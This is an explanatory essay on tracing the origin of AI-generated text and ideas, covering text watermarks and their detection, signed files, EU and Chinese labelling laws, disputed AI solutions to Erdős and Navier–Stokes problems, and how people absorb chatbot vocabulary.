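The buying may also miss some rare books. According to Maiberg's report, as quoted by FlowingData, booksellers suspect that buyers are working through the list of ISBNs, because the large orders never include very rare books that lack one. ISBNs are serial numbers for published books, and the system dates only from around 1970. A scan in a company's private collection may keep the company's next model closer to human writing, but it doesn't help historians who can't see it.

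### How a text watermark works

An AI company can also mark text as its model writes it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the company's method as a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. The method relies on choices that hardly matter to the reader. For example, a model might rate "overcast" and "grey" as equally suitable after "The weather today was cold and", and would normally pick one at random. With a watermark, a secret key determines the random part of the choice.

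SynthID-Text does this by holding a knockout tournament between possible next words. With a single round, it works like this:

1. A program combines the key with the last few words and uses the result to give every possible next word a 0 or a 1. To anyone without the key, these digits look like coin tosses.
2. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities. Both may be the same word.
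3. If one candidate has a 1 and the other a 0, the model writes the one with the 1. If the digits match, it picks either candidate at random.
4. The chosen word becomes part of the preceding text, so the next choice gets new digits.

To test a text, someone with the key works out the digit of every word. If the text was written without that key, about half of the digits should be 1s. If the model gave its possible words probabilities $p_1,p_2,\dots$, the expected share of 1s in watermarked text is

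$$\frac12+\frac14\left(1-\sum_i p_i^2\right).$$

The sum is the chance that both candidates are the same word, in which case the tournament has no effect. When they differ, the winner has a 1 three times out of four, because it has a 1 whenever at least one candidate does.

The next table shows how many choices it takes, on average, for the count of 1s to reach five standard deviations above half. Unmarked text would reach that threshold by chance only about once in 3.5 million tests.

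| What the model could write next | Expected share of 1s | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely words | 72.5% | about 120 |
| Two equally likely words | 62.5% | 400 |
| Two words, at 90% and 10% | 54.5% | about 3,100 |
| Only one word | 50% | no number is enough |

The full method runs several rounds with new digits in each, so it needs fewer words, but the pattern is the same. Code and factual passages carry less of a watermark because they leave the model less choice. Anthropic's example is Newton's *Principia*, where the only right next word is "Mathematica". Short texts are also difficult. The experts who drafted the EU's code of practice on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

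Averaged over all possible digits, the one-round version leaves the model using each word as often as before, although critics worry that watermarks make writing worse. A word with probability $p$ wins with probability $p^2+2p(1-p)\cdot\frac12=p$. Google DeepMind also tested its watermark with Gemini users and found no significant difference in their ratings. United Nations University describes a different kind of watermark, in which the key selects a "green list" of words that the model consistently favours. This changes the model's probabilities, though a list that changes with the preceding words spreads the effect over the whole vocabulary.

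### Watermarks that pass into later models

The average hides a small bias that another model can learn. The same key always gives the same digits after the same few words. Suppose "grey" gets a 1 and "overcast" a 0 after "today was cold and". A model that would otherwise choose the two words equally often will then write "grey" 75% of the time, and a model trained on enough of its text may learn the same bias.

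In 2024 Tom Sander and co-authors showed that such traces are detectable, using watermarks older than SynthID-Text, and called models that carry them "radioactive". They further trained an openly available model on text of which only 5% was watermarked, and could still detect the trace. The chance of getting such a result from a model never trained on watermarked text was less than 1 in 100,000.

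This lets developers test whether a model has learned from marked output, even if they can't see its training data. They need the key, though, and the test doesn't show which of the model's abilities or ideas came from that text or whether the training did any harm.

### What a mark can't prove

A watermark can show that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words. If Claude translates a novel, it chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries a watermark even though a person invented the story. If Claude only corrects the punctuation of an essay, it may make too few changes for a test to detect the watermark. Anthropic acknowledges that its test can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited.

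The absence of a mark proves even less. The text may come from an older model, another company's model with a different key, or an openly available model run without a watermark. A person or another model may also have paraphrased it. Some older Claude models may not mark text reliably when a customer changes settings such as temperature, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

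Few people can check for these marks. Anthropic's detector for text was still in private preview in early December 2026, open to groups such as regulators, journalists, researchers and selected companies. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that the law promises people clear information while most of them can't access the detectors. A developer cleaning a web collection would need access to every company's detector. Publishing the keys would let anyone check for the marks, but it would also let anyone remove or forge them.

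### Signed files

Images and other files can carry a signed label, with or without a hidden pattern. The usual standard is from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A program calculates the file's hash, adds a statement such as "made with Claude" and signs both with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the label and whether the file has changed since.

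Camera manufacturers and photo-editing software use the same standard. OpenAI combines it with a SynthID watermark on images, as described in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). It extended its watermarking to audio in July 2026. The watermark may survive a screenshot or a change of format, either of which can strip out the label. A label offers little protection for ordinary text because copying and pasting the words leaves it behind.

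A valid signature proves that the holder of a key signed a file, but the holder may still be wrong or dishonest about where the contents came from. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen that shows an AI-generated picture. A columnist's signature shows who submitted an article, but not whether its argument came from a chatbot.

### Legal duties to mark AI output

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect them as AI-generated. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that providers whose systems were already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. They now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

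The law explains why watermarks became common so quickly. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice on how to comply (European Commission, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers. Anthropic marks text worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit the marks to one region. OpenAI announced in October that it was extending its marks to text in the EU.

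The duty has gaps that matter for tracing where a text came from. It doesn't cover tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change what the user supplied. A separate rule requires publishers to tell readers when AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, but not if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore legally publish such an article without a visible label.

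China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, rely more on platforms. AI services must add visible labels in many cases and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Platforms then check for the hidden labels and tell users whether a post is confirmed, possible or suspected AI content. The first two categories rest on a record or a declaration by the user, but a platform can apply the third based on other signs in the content, which involves the guesswork that labels were meant to avoid.

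### Fresh human writing

None of these marks produces new human writing, but developers can license some. Publishers Weekly's *Federal Judge Rules AI Training Is Fair Use in Anthropic Copyright Case* mentions deals that the publishers HarperCollins and Wiley made in 2024, and Reddit sells access to its users' posts. A licence gives developers permission to use text but doesn't establish that a person wrote it, and recent posts may include as much machine writing as other websites do.

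Companies such as Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists to write answers or judge a model's work. Developers know who submitted each answer and can require people to work without AI, although some annotators use it anyway. Supervising people in a room without other devices would give much better evidence that they wrote the answers or judgments themselves, but it would cost more.

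Suppose a specialist costs $50 an hour and writes 500 words in that time. A million words then cost $100,000, which is affordable for a test set. A trillion words would cost $100 billion, and large models train on many trillions. Paid writing can keep a human reference up to date, but it can't replace the web as the main source of training text.

Recorded interactions are far cheaper because people produce them while doing something else. A word processor can log each sentence a person types, each suggestion a model makes and which suggestions the person deletes. This log separates the person's writing from the model's better than the finished document does, but it is incomplete if the person types in answers from a chatbot on their phone. Shumailov and co-authors predicted on Light Blue Touchpaper in 2023 that machine writing on the web would give an advantage to firms that had already scraped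 the web or that control access to people at scale. Interaction records fit this prediction because a company with a popular product can collect records every day that its competitors can't.

### Records for developers and for historians

To limit drift, developers need a steady supply of new human writing, a dated archive for measuring changes, and some way to reduce the share of unchecked machine output, but they don't need to know the origin of every text. Even a watermark that covers only some machine output can help. Suppose people wrote 40 of every 100 new pages, and the developer can detect a watermark on 60% of the machine-written pages. Removing the marked pages leaves 40 human pages and 24 machine pages, which raises the human share from 40% to 62.5%. In Turgeman and Tirer's model, a human share above half is enough for errors to shrink as fast as they would with human data alone.

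The same result is of little use to a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote one of the remaining pages, since more than a third of them are machine-written and none carries a mark. A historian studying a particular poem or article needs evidence about that text, such as a dated copy, earlier drafts or a signed record of who published it. A copy of the poem from 2015 would show that no chatbot wrote it, but if the earliest copy dates from 2025, even a valid signature from the poet doesn't settle whether a chatbot did.

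## Can the origin of an idea be established?

A dated copy or a signature can show who published a text, but the idea in it may have come from another person or from a model. Anyone tracing an idea has to ask separately whether it is new, whether it is correct, and who contributed it. A proof checker such as Lean can establish only whether it is correct. It will accept a correct proof whether a student copied it, a mathematician worked it out alone, or a model assembled it from older papers.

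It is hard to establish that an idea is new because no search can rule out a forgotten paper that contains an earlier version. A single such paper, if found, shows that the idea is not new. The answer also depends on whose knowledge counts, since an idea can be new to the person who asked for it and familiar to every specialist.

### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, researchers at OpenAI announced or suggested that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Bloom marks a problem as open only to show that he hasn't seen a paper that solves it, and GPT-5 had found such papers. The technology site The Decoder reports that the researchers retracted or amended their claims.

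The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to ten of the problems and partial solutions to 11 more. These were mistakenly presented as new proofs.

The next false alarm came on Christmas morning, when Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a solution to Problem 333 that Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had obtained from a model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out a few hours later that Erdős had settled the problem in 1977. The model may have learned the solution from that paper or found it independently, and the paper's date is consistent with both.

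In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site marked as open. Using Gemini, the team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

But some results have no known source in earlier work. Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728 in January, and nobody could find an earlier solution. The unit distance problem, a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about distances between points on a plane, is a stronger case. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample using tools from algebraic number theory that no one had successfully applied to the problem before. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so a forgotten disproof is unlikely. Others soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture. They would probably have done so earlier if the approach had been familiar.

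Researchers can reduce the risk of false discoveries by fixing the list of problems in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 problems that were open in August 2026, which Bloom selected for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. The fixed list lets readers see the failures as well as the successes, though even Bloom could have missed an old paper that already contained a solution.

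### Old ideas in new words

An earlier solution to a mathematical problem is fairly easy to recognise once somebody finds it. Earlier work is harder to recognise in a research proposal, because a model can describe an old method in new terms. Gupta and Pruthi (*All That Glitters is Not Novel*, 2025) asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 research documents written by language models. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 36 of them for the study. Other researchers had published the remaining 14 to show what such systems could do.

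The experts scored each document from 1, for completely original work, to 5, for a method that matched one or two earlier papers step by step. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). The figure rises to 36% with the cases where the authors could not be reached. The experts rated only two documents as completely original.

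One AI-generated proposal for measuring a model's uncertainty built a "resonance graph" from the model's answers. A 2023 paper had done the same with a "weighted adjacency matrix", and the other steps matched too. Experts had read the proposal in an earlier study, which found that people rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. They didn't notice the overlap, probably because they were judging novelty and not looking for a source.

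Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detection, using 480 published papers that GPT-4o had disguised as new proposals. The main difficulty is finding the right paper among millions. GPT-4o recognised the match 89% of the time when it saw a proposal next to its source, but 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source through an academic search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on the search task was 51.3%. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin detected no plagiarism in a sample of 36 proposals.

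Passing a search that can miss antecedents is weak evidence that an idea is new. Suppose half of a system's proposals have an antecedent, and the search finds it two thirds of the time and never flags a new proposal by mistake. Out of 100 proposals, all 50 new ones pass, along with about 17 old ones, so about a quarter of those that pass are old.

The 24% figure needs some care. Gupta and Pruthi told the experts to presume plagiarism, and in four cases the researchers who wrote the source papers lowered the score by two points or more. Nobody searched human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show whether people borrow less. It also used models from 2024. Even a match doesn't show how the idea got into the proposal. The system began by retrieving related papers, so it may have taken a method from one of those rather than from its training data.

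### Tracing an idea into the training data

The most direct way to trace a model's output is to look for the same words in its training data. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that does this for the institute's own models within seconds. Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models because the developers keep their training data private. Matching words would also miss the resonance graph, which shared its source's method but not its wording.

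Another approach is to estimate how the model would have turned out without a particular training example. Retraining a large model for every example would cost far too much, so researchers approximate the result with influence functions. Let $L(x)$ be the model's loss on an output $x$, and suppose the model trained on $n$ examples. Removing the example $z$ changes that loss by about

$$\Delta L(x)\approx\frac1n\,\nabla L(x)^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z).$$

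Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which changing the model's internal numbers would increase the loss fastest, and $H$ describes how the average training loss curves around the finished model. A large positive value means the model would have been less likely to produce the output without training on $z$, so $z$ helped produce it.

Influence functions estimate how much each training passage affected a model's output. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the larger models, the most influential passages often shared the output's theme but not its wording. This makes the method more promising for tracing ideas than a search for matching words.

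A text can influence a model's output without contributing an idea to it. A manual on how to write Lean code, for example, may strongly influence a proof without containing any of the mathematics. Repetition causes the opposite problem. If 20 papers describe the same method, removing any one of them from the training data changes almost nothing, so all 20 seem unimportant even though the model would never have produced the method without them.

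Recursive training makes it even harder to trace an idea to a person. If a model learned the idea from an earlier model's output, tracing leads only to that output. Going further back would require the earlier model and its training data, and the same for every generation before it.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) look at the training set as a whole. They focus on facts that occur in it exactly once, which they call monofacts. The Good–Turing estimate, a classic statistical result, uses such items to predict how much remains unseen. If someone collects 1,000 facts and 200 of them turn up only once, about 20% of the facts they collect next will be new.

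A well-calibrated model should accordingly give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in its training data. Some of these are true, and Uzunoglu and colleagues count them as discoveries. The rest are hallucinations. They assume that discoveries come from a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each of which has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true. Within the frontier,

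$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\text{discoveries}}{\text{hallucinations}}\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

The model makes one hallucination for each discovery if every candidate has an even chance of being correct, and nine if every candidate has a 10% chance.

Let $\mu$ be the monofact rate and $\rho$ the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier, where almost all statements are false. For a well-calibrated model with plenty of data, the expected share of discoveries in its output is between $\alpha(1-\rho)\mu$ and $\beta\mu$. With $\mu=20\%$, $\alpha=10\%$, $\beta=50\%$ and $\rho=50\%$, the expected share is between 1% and 10%.

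Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes that would produce a given activity. They counted the proposals that exactly matched results from after the models' cutoff dates. Training sets with more monofacts consistently led to more discoveries, and greater variety in the training data did not explain the difference.

If this holds more widely, many discoveries have no single source to trace, because they depend on a large number of rare facts, none of which contains the answer. Models trained recursively without human data lose these facts first, so they could become less able to make discoveries even while their common knowledge stays intact.

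### Models that stop at a date

A model can't have copied a discovery if all its training text is older than the discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model on knowledge from before 1905 and checking whether it can invent special relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version in which a committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and the system receives a curated collection of everything known before it.

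Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried something similar. According to *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*, Hla trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and removed references to later physics. Hla then gave it the experimental results that had puzzled physicists at the time. The model had occasional success, at one point concluding that light must come in separate pieces, but it also explained particles in terms of steam engines and rivers.

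It is hard to keep later information out of a model meant to learn only from text written before a certain date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still writes "Digitized by Google", and another with a 1930 cutoff that correctly names the US president in 1936. Scanned books contain modern library stamps and notes, and post-training usually relies on answers from modern people or models.

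Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they allowed only answers taken from old documents, and each word of an answer had to appear in the source passage or on a short list of common function words. Some modern influence may remain, because Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples and a language model helped select them.

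They then measured the model's surprise at descriptions of 2,344 historical events, meaning how improbable it rated the text. Surprise was higher for later events in models with historical cutoffs, but stayed fairly flat in a modern model. This doesn't prove that a cutoff holds, because in the same kind of test with classical Chinese, *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found that surprise also rose for models without the intended cutoff, including one whose training collection contained the test text.

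The small amount of old text also limits what these models can do. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM answered 27.9% correctly, where guessing would give about 25%. A smaller modern model answered 51.6% correctly. If a model this weak fails to discover relativity, the failure isn't very informative about language models in general. A success would be more informative, but only if the researchers could rule out a leak.

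The choice of evidence can also give away part of the answer. In 1900 nobody knew which of the many odd results in physics would turn out to matter. A researcher who gives a model the right three experiments has already used hindsight to do some of the work. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, describes a test that avoids this problem, in which researchers invent hidden rules and fictitious instruments, and the model has to design experiments that reveal the rules. The answer can't be in any earlier text, though an invented world may be much simpler than the real one.

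Other researchers test modern models on papers published after the models' training cutoffs. *InquiTree* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse on these papers, and concludes that much of their apparent skill comes from material they have already seen. *IdeaScientist* (2026) warns that blocking a model from looking up recent papers does not control for what it already remembers.

A model solving an open problem is a better experiment of the same kind, because the model can be as strong as its developers can make it and no published text contains the solution. The solution could still have come from somebody's unpublished work, if the model or the people running it had access to it.

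### The Navier–Stokes dispute

This possibility became a public dispute in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in finite time. The official rules allow a solution in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had spent several years building blowups with less smooth forces. Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained their method in a post on Mastodon. They start with one solution and add small, rapid ripples in a confined area. The slower motion amplifies the ripples until they dominate, and then the process repeats.

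Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended this method in a private collaboration. They used several AI models, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. On 15 August they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They verified the proof in Lean a week later.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of what followed. On 1 September, OpenAI researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave the official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without a force, to separate groups of agents. After about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had found a blowup for the Euler equations with no force. The researchers moved more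 agents to Navier–Stokes, showed them the Euler result, and used Codex to pass useful insights between groups. The solution came on 5 September.

Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, after hearing that news of the pair's progress had reached the company. They spoke on 6 September. Buckmaster published a statement late the next day, and OpenAI released its proof on 8 September.

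Buckmaster's position is more cautious than much of the coverage suggests. Hearing that OpenAI's solution used a force was "a bright red flag" to Buckmaster, who knew of almost nobody else working on that approach. Buckmaster also asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. But Buckmaster says in the statement, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", and acknowledges not having seen the proof or knowing whether OpenAI had used the data. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

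OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public. It also points out that the two Euler results differ, because only one uses a force. In its first statement, the company said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. But a day later, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem*, the company told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

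These statements don't contradict each other. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) says the pair had worked together for about a year. The stronger denial covers the August breakthrough but not their earlier drafts.

Similarity between the proofs would not be enough to establish copying, because both teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's published work, according to Quanta Magazine. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet. An unnecessary step or unusual constant that appeared in both OpenAI's proof and the pair's private drafts, but in no published paper, would be stronger evidence of copying. Scholars who compare old manuscripts look for shared mistakes for the same reason, since two scribes are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.

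OpenAI holds most of the other evidence. The agents' 2.7 million messages could show when the successful approach first appeared and what the agents had read just before. The full set of prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair, would show what people had suggested to the agents. An independent examiner could also search the training data for the drafts or anything derived from them.

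An examiner with access to all of this could probably confirm or exclude direct copying. A subtler influence through training would be much harder to exclude. The cleanest test would be to retrain the model without the disputed data and repeat the search, but OpenAI put the cost of such a search for a customer at $15 million, not including any retraining.

The content of the rumour matters too. Someone who hears that a problem has been solved knows that it is worth working on, and someone who hears how it was solved knows where to start. Neither contribution would appear in a training record.

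In November, the pair went beyond the September result. Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved blowup for Navier–Stokes with no outside force, and that they had done the same for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. They relied heavily on AI for both proofs. The proofs show how far the pair's work could go, but not what went into OpenAI's model in September.

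### Does origin matter once an idea is verified?

Philosophers use the term genetic fallacy for judging an idea by its source instead of its merits. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because of the evidence for it, regardless of how he thought of it. The mathematician Tim Gowers took the same view of the unit distance proof, saying that it would have deserved acceptance by a leading journal if a human had written it.

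People also build on what they have read. Buckmaster and Alpöge began with someone else's method and said so. If a result couldn't be an insight because it recombined existing ideas, very few results in human mathematics would count as insights.

The argument works well for a checked proof, but much less well for claims that a reader can't check. Suppose 11 articles give an opinion on whether a treatment works, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If the opinions are independent, the majority will be right 92% of the time. If they all came from the same chatbot, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. The articles may look the same in both cases, so a reader needs to know where the opinions came from to decide how much weight to give their agreement.

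Credit also depends on where the ideas came from, however good the proof. Wouter van Doorn, who has worked on many Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that AI should get most of the credit for a lot of van Doorn's recent papers because the ideas came from it. Credit also affects what people do next. Tao warned in September, Live Science reports, that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off a huge AI effort. Such secrecy would keep new human work out of future models' training data.

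*AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration in September that criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of checking results, giving credit and passing on understanding. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported that mathematicians were not learning much from OpenAI's solution. A mathematician quoted in The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* compared such work to having machines lift weights for you at the gym.

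In November, Tao ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them. The Euler proof was readable. The Navier–Stokes paper had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis existed only as an enormous Lean file.

Whether people can understand a proof doesn't depend directly on who found it. People can write unreadable proofs, and van Doorn turns ideas from models into simpler and more general arguments. But an author can often explain why a step is there. Tao notes that mathematicians can at least ask Alpöge about the Riemann proof.

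In *Languages of Art* (1968), the philosopher Nelson Goodman offers a different reason to keep track of origins. He imagines a Rembrandt next to a copy so good that nobody can tell them apart by looking. He argues that knowing which is which still matters, because it gives the viewer a reason to look for a difference and to learn to see it. In the 1930s and 1940s, experts accepted Han van Meegeren's forgeries as Vermeers. Once people had sorted the forgeries from the real Vermeers, they could see how much the forgeries resembled one another.

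Applied to AI, the argument favours recording origins before anyone knows what the records will show. Suppose that medical papers written by models tend to overlook a certain side effect. Researchers in 2035 could check for this pattern and correct it if they had records of which papers came from models, but they may never notice it otherwise.

Goodman also distinguished paintings, which can have forged copies, from poems, where any correctly spelled copy is as genuine as any other. Similarly, if a person and a model write exactly the same proof, nobody will ever find a difference between the two texts. The argument gives a reason to look for patterns across many texts, but it doesn't make a verified proof any less valid.

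### Can form alone carry an idea?

Some critics think a model can't originate an idea because its words have no meaning for it. In 2020, the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language, the words themselves, has no way to learn what those words mean. They define meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate.

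"Climbing towards NLU" describes a thought experiment in which two people stranded on separate islands send messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and eventually replies in place of one of them. It handles small talk well, but then a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it can't work out a useful answer.

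On this view, any meaning in a model's text comes from the people who wrote its training data and the person who reads the output. An unfamiliar sentence could still be useful, but a person would have to turn it into an idea.

One reply is that the relations between words contain much of their meaning. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that a concept's meaning depends largely on its role among other concepts. An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues gives this view some support. They trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity, and changing that activity changed the moves it predicted. The model had learned something about the board from form alone. However, Othello is a small formal system, and the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn what a bear is in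 this way.

Another reply is that current models train on more than form. They learn from images, programs that run or crash, and proofs that a checker accepts or rejects. Bender and Koller themselves accept that a system might learn meaning from text combined with other information about the world.

In mathematics, people can recognise an insight, in the sense used here, without resolving the dispute. Lean also works on form alone, and it can verify that a proof is valid without understanding it. If the proof is new as well, it is an insight whether or not the model understood it.

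The researcher Tom Zahavy makes a narrower objection. According to The Decoder, Zahavy accepts that language models can choose the most plausible explanation from a known set, as a doctor does with symptoms, and that a model could probably derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. But he argues that they can't invent a cause that language has no template for. The unit distance proof doesn't refute this, because the model combined tools that mathematicians had already named. A clearer counterexample would be a model introducing a new explanatory concept that scientists then found they needed.

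## What happens when people learn from the models too?

New human writing limits drift only if it brings something the models lack. Turgeman and Tirer's theorem, for example, assumes that new human samples are centred on the truth, whatever the models produce. But someone who talks to a chatbot every day may use its phrases and arguments even in an essay they write unaided, and Bestvater and colleagues note that about half of US adults now use chatbots.

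A small change to the theorem's arithmetic gives an idea of how much harm this could do. Suppose people adopt a fifth of any difference between the models' habits and their own. Their writing then corrects only four fifths of the models' error, so a batch that is 60% human works like one that is 48% human. Below 50%, errors fade more slowly than they would with human data alone.

### Words that people picked up

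In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for this influence in unscripted speech, where speakers can't paste in a chatbot's text. They first had GPT models edit older human texts, to find which words the models used more often than the original writers had. They then counted those words in 824,634 podcast episodes, the latest from April 2026, after using a classifier to remove scripted ones. They compared each word with a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT but that the models didn't use more often.

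Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted. Its use rose by about 30% in business and education podcasts and 9% in a general sample, and fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

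Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then dropped to 15% below the comparison in science podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. By then people were talking about the word as a sign of AI, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common than before.

Yakura and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot is enough to cause such a change by having 496 people play a picture-guessing game with one. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

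The experiment measured an effect after minutes rather than months. People copy words from human partners about as much, but it is unusual for so many people to have the same few conversation partners, as they now do.

In scientific writing the change is larger, but its cause is harder to establish. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examined 15.1 million abstracts and projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as projected. The study found 454 words with unusual increases in 2024, compared with 190 in 2021, during the pandemic. The pandemic words were mostly nouns for new subjects, such as "remdesivir", while the 2024 words were mostly verbs and adjectives with little connection to the subject.

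Kobak and colleagues grouped these style words and found that the share of abstracts with at least one of them was about 13.5 percentage points higher than expected. They concluded that AI had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. But word counts can't show whether a scientist had ChatGPT polish an abstract or had picked up the words and used them unaided. Kobak and colleagues suspect that people picking up the words has had a much smaller and slower effect. If they're wrong, 13.5% is not a firm lower bound on the use of AI.

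Conference talks show a similar change. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning papers with 1,000 presentations and found that words typical of AI, such as "significant", were becoming more common in both. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, so the podcasts are better evidence that people have absorbed the words.

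A change in vocabulary does no obvious harm, but it complicates the tests for drift. If people start to talk like chatbots, a model's loss on new human text can fall because that text has become more like the model's output. That is another reason to test models on older human text.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Do people take up ideas from models as well as words? In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered help.

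The raters judged stories by writers with access to five ideas to be 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those by unaided writers, with "useful" meaning suitable for their audience and for publication. The writers who scored lowest on an earlier word test of creativity gained the most, and those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

But the stories from writers with access to AI were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the others in its group was 0.9 points higher when writers could get one AI idea and 0.7 points higher when they could get up to five. These increases are about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories.

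Each story can be rated more novel while the collection becomes less varied, because each rater read only six stories. If a model gives one writer in ten the same plot, 89% of raters will see that plot at most once, and it will seem fresh to them. An editor who reads a thousand submissions would see it about a hundred times.

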